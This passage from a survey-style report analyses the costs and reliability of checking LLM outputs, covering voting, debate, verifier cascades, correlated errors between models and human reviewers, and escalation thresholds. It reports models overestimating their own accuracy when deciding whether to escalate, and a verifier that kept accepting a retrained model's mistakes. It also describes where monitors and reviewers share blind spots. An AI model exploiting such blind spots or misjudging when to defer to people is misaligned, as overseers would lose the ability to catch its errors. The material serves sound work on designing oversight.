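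Results on larger models also give little support to self-correction. Wunderlich and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B was less accurate with self-correction than with a single answer. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), one round of self-review raised Qwen3-8B's average score only from 50.0 to 50.1. Voting raised it to 52.2 but used 64 samples, so that comparison wasn't at equal cost.

### Grounds for overturning a vote

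After taking a vote, a system can still do more to check the result. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on 150 competition mathematics questions, using three open reasoning models: R1-8B (a distilled DeepSeek model), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

Ma and Zhang first took a vote over 16 answers from each model. They then collected eight more answers and replaced the winning answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The eight came from more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or a second model acting as a helper. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points.

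| Source of the eight answers | 5 must agree | 6 must agree | 7 must agree | 8 must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| More accurate helper | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

Averages like these combine rescues, where a wrong answer becomes right, with regressions, where a right answer becomes wrong. With five programs in agreement, there were 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases. With six, there were 2.6 rescues and no regressions, removing about 12% of the errors left after the vote. An operator whose customers notice when a correct refund becomes wrong would probably prefer six.

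More reasoning by the same model did little because it usually confirmed the vote or produced no agreement. Running the programs, and not only writing them, seems to have mattered. In a small test, when gpt-oss-20b predicted what its programs would print instead of running them, its predictions never overturned a vote. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though it changed the answer on only five distinct questions.

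When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the original 16 responses only 43% of the time, so even a perfect verifier choosing from those 16 could not have corrected more than half of the errors. All three methods used eight extra responses, but those responses differed in length, so the methods' costs in the table aren't exactly equal.

### Separate attempts or one long session

Agents can run their code and learn from the result. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) tested whether this is a better use of money than starting again from nothing. It used 216 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and three models, including OpenAI's o3, with a limit of $2 or 50 model calls per problem.

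One study compared separate attempts, each a complete program written in one call, with a single agent that could run and debug its code in a terminal, and with three shorter agent sessions that each had a third of the budget. Separate attempts solved more problems than either agent setup at every budget and level of difficulty, whether the budget was measured in dollars or calls. The agents often kept adjusting an approach that was too slow to work, and as their history grew, their cost rose faster than the number of calls.

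Dong and Shigida also derive a way to compare methods with different prices. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, the best method to repeat is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

Suppose a single call costs $0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent session costs $0.50 and succeeds 50% of the time. The formula gives 2.1 for the call and 1.4 for the agent. Ten calls cost the same as one agent session, and at least one of the ten succeeds about 65% of the time. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the success rate p is known for the specific problem.

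The result depends heavily on the contest's automatic judge. A problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any attempt, so separate attempts had a free, perfect verifier. A business with ten refund calculations, only one of them correct, can't use them unless it can tell which one is right. Contest problems are also self-contained, while an agent repairing a large program has to explore its files first. The finding applies best to tasks with reliable tests and a short description.

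### Debate or voting

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Many debates end with a vote, so part of any gain may come from the vote. Choi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that majority voting accounts for most of debate's gains. They also showed mathematically that if the models are equally easily swayed by right and wrong answers, discussion doesn't raise the expected share of right ones.

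In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a single answer, a vote of three and a debate, each limited to 960 generated tokens. They tested two eight-billion-parameter models on two question sets, and debate was best in only one of the four combinations. On GSM8K, Llama scored 83.3% with the vote and 60.7% with debate. The debate split its tokens across seven calls, which probably left little room for arithmetic.

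Wunderlich and colleagues do find a gain beyond voting. With Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, one answer scored 64.3%, voting 68.7% and debate 70.0% at comparable budgets. Mixture-of-agents, a related method in which each round of answers combines those from the round before, reached 71.4%. These are the best results from many configurations, chosen on the same 1,000 questions, so they somewhat overstate accuracy. The 1.3-point difference between debate and voting could also be chance with that many questions.

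Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, had GPT-4o infer details such as a product's shape from its picture and title. With ten calls each, they report 86.7% for voting and 87.9% for debate. However, 87.9% is exactly the score from choosing the best number of debate rounds separately for each product category. With five rounds throughout, which is what ten calls allow for two agents, debate scored 86.8% by their own figures, practically the same as voting. Debate with two rounds scored 87.4% using only four calls, so it may still have a small advantage of about 12 more products out of 1,610.

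*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports uneven gains. At the same budget, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight tests with debate and 71.6% with voting, while OLMo-3-7B averaged 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions on moral scenarios, where its score rose from 30% to 50%. Its average gain on the other seven tests was 0.8 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that debate helps when a minority of the models has the right answer and the others can recognise it, as long as this happens more often than discussion turns a correct majority wrong.

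Fan, Yoon and Ji (*iMAD*, 2026) report higher accuracy for debate than for a vote among five sampled answers on all six of their tests. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 81.9% with debate and 77.3% with voting, and debate used 16% more tokens. But their default setting removed randomness from the model's answers. If they also used it for the vote, the five samples would have been nearly identical and voting could hardly have helped. Compared with a single answer, debate corrected 11.9% of the medical answers and changed 6.6% from right to wrong.

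On this evidence, debate is probably about a point more accurate than voting on some tasks and less accurate on others. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found voting at least as good as debate, although debate beat a single long chain of thought at equal token counts. Debate also takes longer than voting, since no model can revise its answer until the others have finished. In Huang and Caragea's tests, one round of discussion raised GPT-4o's response time from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds.

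### A stronger model or more checks

Money for extra samples could also buy a better model. Mirzaei's figures allow a rough comparison if computing cost is proportional to model size times tokens generated. On GSM8K, one answer from the 7-billion-parameter model was right 90.1% of the time. Voting with the 3-billion-parameter model reached 85.4% for about the same compute, and 89.0% with 16 samples, which took seven times the compute. On the harder MATH-500, voting with 16 samples from the smaller model beat one answer from the larger model, 69.3% to 67.9%, again at seven times the compute.

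Adding a helper model can hide the same problem. When Qwen3-30B could overturn R1-8B's votes, R1-8B's accuracy rose by 14 points to 83.6%, eliminating nearly half of its errors. But a vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers alone was right 84.0% of the time, so the 16 answers from R1-8B added computation without improving accuracy. Ma and Zhang found no pair of models that clearly beat its stronger member working alone.

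A larger model isn't always better at fact-checking. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 real-world claims, each with a fixed set of evidence. A 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged only 156 correctly. The larger model left more claims undecided and was no more accurate on those it did decide.

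More checks helped the smaller model a little. A vote over five runs got 196 claims right. In a more elaborate procedure, two roles proposed quoted evidence, code checked the quotations, and another role audited them. When this procedure could replace the model's verdict, it got 195 right at a similar cost, so the extra roles improved accuracy no more than repetition did. An operator should compare models on the task itself before paying for a bigger one.

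For the customer-service assistant, the second model catches half of the errors and costs 6.8 cents per case, including the cost of false alarms. A stronger main model that made half as many errors would be better value if it added less than 6.8 cents per case. Staff would also no longer have to release correct replies held by mistake. An operator who already uses the strongest model available has to choose among checks.

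### Comparisons nobody has made

None of these studies includes a policy check or a human reviewer, so they don't show whether a business should spend its next dollar on more samples, a spending limit or a person's time. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands compared people with a screening model, but not at equal cost. In the customer-service example, one $3 review by a person costs as much as 150 readings by the second model. Those readings seem unlikely to catch what a person with access to the warehouse record can, but nobody has tested the two on the same cases.

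These comparisons also rarely include retrieval. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) is an exception, and compares it with voting, self-refinement and selection by a verifier. Equal token counts wouldn't make that comparison entirely fair, because only retrieval adds new information.

Most of the studies measure accuracy on mathematics or exam questions with one known answer. A more useful experiment would test each technique on several thousand past refunds, some of them wrong, with the same budget in dollars, including staff time. It would report catch rates, false alarm rates and the money lost to missed errors. It would also need to test combinations of techniques, since a cheap check that catches errors the reviewer misses may be worth more than a better check that catches the same errors as the reviewer.

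## Why stacked checks miss the same errors

Suppose each of two checks misses 20% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, the second check also misses 20% of the errors that got past the first, so 4% of errors get past both (0.2 × 0.2). A third such check would reduce this to 0.8%. In practice, more errors usually get through, because an error that one check misses is often harder than average for the next to catch.

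Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the overlap. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

For two checks that each miss 20%, this is 4% plus 16% times ρ. A correlation of 0.4 gives 10.4%, which is 2.6 times the 4% they would both miss if their errors were uncorrelated. The overlap can't exceed the miss rate of the better check, here 20%, and at that point the other check adds nothing. The overlap could also be below 4% if each check were especially good at catching what the other misses, but that seems to be rare. When Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs drawn from 15 open models, the two models' errors were positively correlated in at least 89% of the comparisons.

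### A reviewer behind the second model

In the customer-service example, the assistant gets 4% of its outputs wrong, and the second model stops half of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 outputs, 9,320 pass, and 200 of those, or about 2.1%, are wrong. A $3 reviewer who sees only these outputs has about half as many errors to find per case. The reviewer's break-even therefore rises from about $95 to about $178, even if the second model and the reviewer miss errors independently.

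Shared errors raise the break-even further. The reviewer misses 20% of all errors, or 80 out of 400. If the second model also missed all 80, the reviewer would still catch 120 of the 200 errors that got through, or 60%, and the break-even would be about $237. The reviewer's catch rate could fall to 40% only if the reviewer also became less careful, perhaps because the second model had already passed the case. The break-even would then be about $355.

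All these figures are above the $60 cost of a mistaken refund, so a refund that has passed the second model doesn't need a reviewer. For a $20,000 transfer, the overlap determines whether using both checks makes sense.

| Checks on large transfers | Errors missed per 10,000 cases | Gain per case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 80 | $636.95 |
| Both, with independent misses | 40 | $717.09 |
| Both, with the greatest possible overlap | 80 | $637.09 |
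| Both, with a reviewer who catches 40% of what is left | 120 | $557.09 |

If the checks miss the same errors as often as possible, the second model saves only 14 cents per case, all because the reviewer has slightly fewer cases to read. If the second model makes the reviewer careless enough to miss 60% of the remaining errors, adding it costs the business about $80 per transfer.

### Each further check gets harder errors

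*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes systems that release an answer only if several similar checks all accept it. In the paper's main example, half of the answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of errors, and the misses of any two checks have a correlation of 0.3. No check rejects a correct answer.

| Number of checks | Wrong share of accepted answers, if independent | Wrong share, with correlation |
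|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Someone who assumed that five checks were independent would underestimate their combined failure rate by a factor of 20. After each check, a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that checks of this type tend to miss. By Han's formula, the second check misses 51% of the errors that got past the first, and the fifth misses 74% of those that got past the first four.

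If some errors fool every check of a given type, adding more of those checks improves reliability only up to a fixed level. Suppose that 10% of the assistant's errors are of this kind, such as refunds based on an outdated price list that every check also uses. At a 4% error rate, about 0.4% of the outputs that pass will still be wrong, however many such checks the operator adds. More checks can also reduce reliability if they keep rejecting correct answers. In one of Han's examples, each check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but almost all the answers that pass a long enough series of checks are wrong.

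These results come from theory and simulation, so the factor of 20 may not apply to a real system. But the mechanism only requires some errors to be harder to catch than others, which is almost certainly true.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

Correlated errors also reduce the value of a vote among different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The test had 1,000 items, and the right answer to each was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

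effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The nine judges had a φ of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would be equivalent to less than 2.6 independent votes.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and they were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

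On two other sets of questions, the panel did worse than its best judge, by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best judge, and an operator would need a graded sample to do the same. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Ambiguous items explain only a little of the correlation between judges, since the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

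Using models from different companies made little difference. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found similar overlap among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both the main model and the checker may therefore reduce total errors, but the two models will probably share a larger proportion of those that remain.

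When models make the same errors, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Voting couldn't recover all of these answers because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

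### When every model fails

A router sends each question to one of several models, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and passes difficult cases to a stronger one. Routers, votes and cascades all return an answer that one of the models gave, so none of them can be right when every model is wrong. If the models are all wrong on a share β of questions, accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), a study of 67 models from 21 providers, starts from this limit.

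An operator can't calculate β from the correlations between pairs of models. In an invented example, two pools each have three models, X, Y and Z, that answer four questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X and Y | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Z | X |
| 3 | Y and Z | Y |
| 4 | None | Z |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. The pairwise correlations are therefore identical, but the ceiling is 100% for pool A and 75% for pool B. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a good vote either, so the operator has to test the vote itself. If these are yes-or-no questions, a majority vote gets only question 4 right in pool A but three questions right in pool B.

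On 330 questions from MATH-500, Chen found that all 67 models failed together on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. A router that always picked a correct model when there was one would have scored 94.8%, which is 11.2 points above the best single model's 83.6%. Any smaller selection of these models would also fail together on those 17 questions, so a business that combines two or three of them has a ceiling of at most 94.8%, and probably lower.

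Multiple-choice tests can make the ceiling look too high, because with enough models, one of them is likely to guess correctly. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA Diamond questions, every model got the same ten wrong. The 98.4% in the Colombian test may be too high for the same reason.

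### What makes checks differ

The ceiling doesn't apply to a system that can get an answer from somewhere else. Several of the hardest questions in the Colombian test were about a document the models had not received, and others depended on court rulings too recent for their training data. Adding models would hardly help with these questions, but supplying the document or ruling might. In the customer-service example, two models that read last year's price list will both approve the wrong refund, while a simple program that looks up the current price will catch the error. Checks that use different evidence probably share the fewest errors, as long as their sources don't contain the same mistake.

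Changing the method can also help, but a different design doesn't guarantee different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 of the most confident errors made by Jev, a decision model that works quite differently from an LLM judge. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. Human raters had also disagreed on many of the 84 items, so the judges may share a reasonable reading of an unclear criterion. A coded rule that compares a refund with the price paid is more clearly different, because it doesn't interpret text.

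The evidence on checking with a model from another family is mixed. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it rose slightly. About half of the shared error came from the m₁·m₂ part of the formula, which depends only on how accurate each model is. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore be better than a weaker one from another.

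Using a verifier from a different model family seems to matter more when one model checks another's work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a verifier accepts more wrong answers the more its own solutions resemble those of the model it is checking. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking themselves and the most from a verifier from another family.

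Chen found a modest gain from mixing models of similar accuracy. Errors were correlated at 0.80 between repeated samples from the best model and at 0.42 between different models. A vote among three different models was about 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best one. Mixing models of unequal accuracy reduced accuracy. Across all possible trios from 15 models, a vote among the three was on average ten points less accurate than the best of them alone on a hard set of questions.

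Models can catch more errors together if any one of them can flag a problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models checked scientific papers for errors that researchers had inserted. Together they found 83.3% of the errors, while the best single model found 71.6%. A majority vote would have missed the errors that only one model found. However, an operator who stops a case whenever any model flags it also has to deal with every model's false alarms.

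People and models tend to make different mistakes. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four models tried to tell synthetic legal evidence from real images. The correlation between two models' results was 0.66 to 0.84, but between people and any one model it was 0.26 to 0.34. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference on 3,957 items from tasks such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. A majority of three people was right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%, but at least one of them was right on 78.0%.

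Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw the model's suggestions. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they also did better on the items that Sonnet got right. An operator who tracked only average accuracy would not have noticed that reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues didn't randomise this comparison, but the result fits other evidence that reviewers trust a machine's advice too much.

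The person can also influence the model. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues. The model repeated all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

### Measuring the overlap

An operator can measure how far two checks overlap on a graded sample:

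1. Take a random sample of outputs before any check has removed some of them.
2. Have an expert mark each output right or wrong without seeing what the checks decided.
3. Run both checks separately on every output in the sample.
4. Count how many of the wrong outputs each check caught, how many both caught, and how many both missed.

Suppose the business in the customer-service example does this and finds 400 errors.

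| | Reviewer caught it | Reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Second model caught it | 184 | 16 |
| Second model missed it | 136 | 64 |

The second model missed 200 errors and the reviewer missed 80. If their misses had been independent, 40 errors would have got past both. Instead, 64 did, a correlation of 0.3. The reviewer caught 136 of the 200 errors that the second model missed, or 68%. Using 68% instead of the reviewer's overall catch rate of 80% raises the reviewer's break-even from $178 to about $209.

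Finding enough errors is difficult. At a 4% error rate, the business would have to grade 10,000 outputs to find 400. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 40 errors, of which the second model would miss about 20, and the business could estimate the reviewer's catch rate on those 20 only to within about 20 percentage points either way. Planting errors takes less work, but Han warns that a checker may easily catch invented errors and still miss the system's real ones. The business could plant copies of its own past mistakes, but only those that someone noticed.

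Amoei and colleagues propose a similar audit for hospitals, in which a clinician and a model diagnose the same cases separately. In their invented example with 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71%. They suggest rejecting a pair whose shared error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors, and collecting more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. At these error rates, even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

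The person who grades the sample can't use one of the checks as the answer key. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used a verifier to check a small model's answers to school mathematics problems, and repeatedly retrained the model on corrections of the answers the verifier had rejected. Measured by the verifier, the error rate of the accepted and corrected answers stayed near 3%. The true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, because the retraining made the model worse and the verifier kept accepting many of its mistakes.

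The operator can also use the same graded sample to check whether combining models is worth trying. Chen's method subtracts the lowest plausible value of β and the best model's accuracy from 100%. On MATH-500, the gain is at most about 13 points (100 − 3.0 − 83.6). If that gain wouldn't justify the cost of running the extra models, the operator can drop the idea without building anything.

Without graded answers, an operator can still find some shared errors by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose that in 100 pairs both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The operator then knows that the shared error rate is at least 6%. The other four errors stay hidden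 because two models that accept only the false claim are as consistent as two models that accept only the true one.

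## Deciding case by case when to call a stronger check

In the customer-service example, having a person review every refund loses $1.13 per case, because 96% of refunds are already right. But a system that can identify the more doubtful refunds could send only those to the reviewer. This is called escalation, and it needs a score for each case and a rule for when the score is too low.

### The reject option

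Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived such a rule for pattern-recognition machines that can decline to give an answer. Suppose an output has probability p of being right, an error costs L, and a strong check costs c and is always right. Accepting the output unchecked costs (1 − p)·L on average, while calling the strong check costs c. The system should therefore accept without the check when

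**p > 1 − c/L**

With a $3 reviewer and a $60 error, the threshold is 95%. For a $20,000 transfer, it is 99.985%.

The threshold for transfers is almost useless in practice. To show that transfers above some score are right 99.985% of the time, the business would have to audit about 20,000 of them without finding an error, so it would do better to review every transfer.

A real reviewer also misses some errors, and the more a reviewer misses, the more doubtful a case must be to justify the call. If we apply the earlier rule to a single case, with 1 − p as the error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors is worth calling when a refund has less than a 93.7% chance of being right. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the threshold falls to about 87%.

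The system's confidence score has to be accurate mainly around the threshold for calling a stronger check. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

### Leaving the decision to the model

Many agents decide for themselves when to ask a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models make this choice in tasks such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in similar cases, then looked for the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

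This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which are from the same family. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated thresholds were above 100%. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated their own accuracy in about two thirds of the conditions.

Telling a model the costs helped some models more than others. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the model should have escalated any answer less than 75% likely to be correct. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62.0% of cases without the cost information, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% with extended reasoning as well. GPT-5-mini reached 87.1% with both. Training Qwen on worked cost calculations raised its score to 100% when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, but the score fell to about 84% when the model had to generate its own. It seems safer to have the model or a verifier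 supply a score and let code compare it with the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that a constant bias in the score raises the expected cost. If the score is five points too high, a refund with a 91% chance of being right gets a score of 96% and passes the 95% threshold. Accepting it costs $5.40 on average, while a review would cost $3.

### Two thresholds

A low score can also justify rejecting an answer without asking anyone. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a system with a weak check, which is cheap and gives a score w between 0 and 1, and a strong check that settles whether the answer is right. If w is calibrated and rejecting a right answer costs H, the three choices have these average costs:

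- accept: (1 − w)·L
- reject: w·H
- call the strong check: c

The system picks the option with the lowest expected cost. It accepts when w is above 1 − c/L, rejects when w is below c/H, and sends everything in between to the strong check. If turning down a valid refund costs $30, the system rejects below 10%, accepts above 95%, and pays the $3 reviewer for the rest. If a wrong rejection costs only $1, because the assistant can try again, paying $3 to avoid one is never worthwhile, so the system never calls the reviewer.

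### Why calibration is not enough

Suppose a score gives every refund a 96% chance of being right. If 4% of refunds are wrong, this score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the system choose which refunds to review.

Suppose another score gives 1,000 of the 10,000 refunds a 70% chance of being correct and the other 9,000 about 98.9%. It is also calibrated, with 300 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. Sending only the first group to the reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves $14,400 and costs $3,035, including false alarms. The net gain is $1.14 per refund across all 10,000, compared with a loss of $1.13 per refund from reviewing every one.

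Kiyani and colleagues call this second property sharpness, meaning that scores are often close to 0 or 1. A score used to decide when to escalate only has to distinguish one case from another, unlike a score used to weight votes.

Some models' confidence scores vary too little to be useful for deciding when to call a stronger model. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades on 2,100 grading decisions, with small models stating their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini Lite's scores fell in such a narrow range that no threshold brought the cascade close to the large model's accuracy.

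### Adjusting the thresholds during use

An operator rarely knows in advance whether a score is calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as results come in. The operator sets two limits: α for the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without the strong check, and β for the share of right answers that it rejects without the strong check. For a single check, α corresponds to one minus the catch rate and β to the false alarm rate.

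Whenever the strong check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm changes the acceptance threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + η·(a − α)/q

Here η is a small step size, q is the probability that the system would call the strong check on the wrong answer, and a is 1 if that answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't. Right answers move the rejection threshold in a similar way.

The system always calls the strong check on answers in the middle band, so q is 1 there. It also has to check a few randomly chosen answers that it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these audits, it could keep accepting wrong answers undetected, because it would get strong-check results only for the middle band.

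Suppose α is 10%, η is 0.001, and the system audits 5% of the answers above the threshold. If an audit finds a wrong answer, the threshold rises by 0.018. A wrong answer in the middle band lowers it by only 0.0001. Dividing by the audit rate, q, makes each audited error count 20 times, to account for the errors that the system didn't audit. The threshold settles where about 10% of wrong answers score above it.

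Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay below their targets plus a margin, whatever cases arrive and however bad the weak check is. But with 5% audits, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of nearly 90 percentage points after 400 wrong answers and about seven after 40,000. In practice the algorithm did much better on mathematics problems, where the targets were 5% and the measured rates ended between 4.3% and 5.3%.

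The guarantee also covers only averages. If the assistant makes 400 errors, 40 of them on large transfers, the system could accept all 40 and still meet a 10% target. The guarantee doesn't limit total losses either, because if the assistant makes five times as many errors, the system can accept five times as many without exceeding the target. An operator could keep separate thresholds for transfers, but would then have fewer cases for learning each pair of thresholds.

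### How many strong checks this saves

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on Sudoku, with a model filling in one digit at a time. A single wrong digit often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

| When the system used the strong check | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
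| Never | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks, and its solve rate was 1.1 percentage points lower. The first checks were the most valuable. Going from no strong checks to the 5% targets took about 24 checks for each extra puzzle solved, while going from there to checking everything took about 155.

The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the system reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks. The weak check was less decisive on these problems, with scores that were 0.36 away from 0.5 on average, compared with 0.47 on the easiest problems. These experiments treat the strong check as infallible. If the strong check is a person who misses errors, the algorithm can only learn to match that person's judgments.

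### When reviews are expensive compared with errors

In a study of escalation in content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026) trained a simple statistical model to predict whether an LLM's verdict was right. The model used the LLM's token probabilities, the LLM's stated confidence, and whether the LLM had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. Those reports also help determine the next step, since a senior reviewer can look for missing evidence but an unclear policy needs rewriting.

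In Bachar and colleagues' example, a review cost about 64% as much as an error, compared with 5% for refunds. By Chow's rule, a review is therefore worthwhile only if the verdict has less than a 36% chance of being right. They report that on a test set of English texts, trusting every GPT-4o-mini verdict cost $127, while escalating 16% of the verdicts reduced the cost to $38.

The $38 is too low because the paper's formula subtracts the loss avoided by each caught error from a total that already excludes it. The paper's accuracy scores imply that about 105 of the 148 escalated verdicts, or 71%, were wrong. Breaking even required 64%, so the real saving was probably less than a tenth. The trained predictor was still much better than the best single signal from the token probabilities. That signal escalated 331 verdicts, and only about 35% of them were wrong. On a set of videos, just under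 half of the verdicts the trained predictor escalated for GPT-4o-mini were wrong, so the reviews would have cost more than they saved.

### From a small model to a large one to a person

In a cascade, the stronger check is often another model that answers the question again. Chow's rule needs a change here, because the second model can be wrong too. If the first model has probability p₁ of being right on a case and the second has p₂, escalating is worthwhile when

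(p₂ − p₁)·L > c

Suppose an error in a drafted reply costs $2 and calling the larger model costs 5 cents. If the small model has an 80% chance of being right and the large one 95%, escalating reduces the expected cost of errors by 30 cents. If the chances are 50% and 52%, it saves only 4 cents, less than the call costs, even though the small model is much less likely to be right than in the first case.

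*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows that this problem limits longer cascades. With eight models to choose from, the best two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model helped on four of five tests if the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty shared by the models, because the system then escalated many questions that the later models also got wrong.

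When an answer depends on several uncertain facts, some of them may not need checking. *Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) gives the example of ten database records that each name the same person as the founder of a different company. If one record is almost certainly right, the person is almost certainly a founder, and checking the other nine adds little. Similarly, a refund assistant that has confirmed a delivery fault doesn't need to pay someone to find out whether the customer also received the wrong size.

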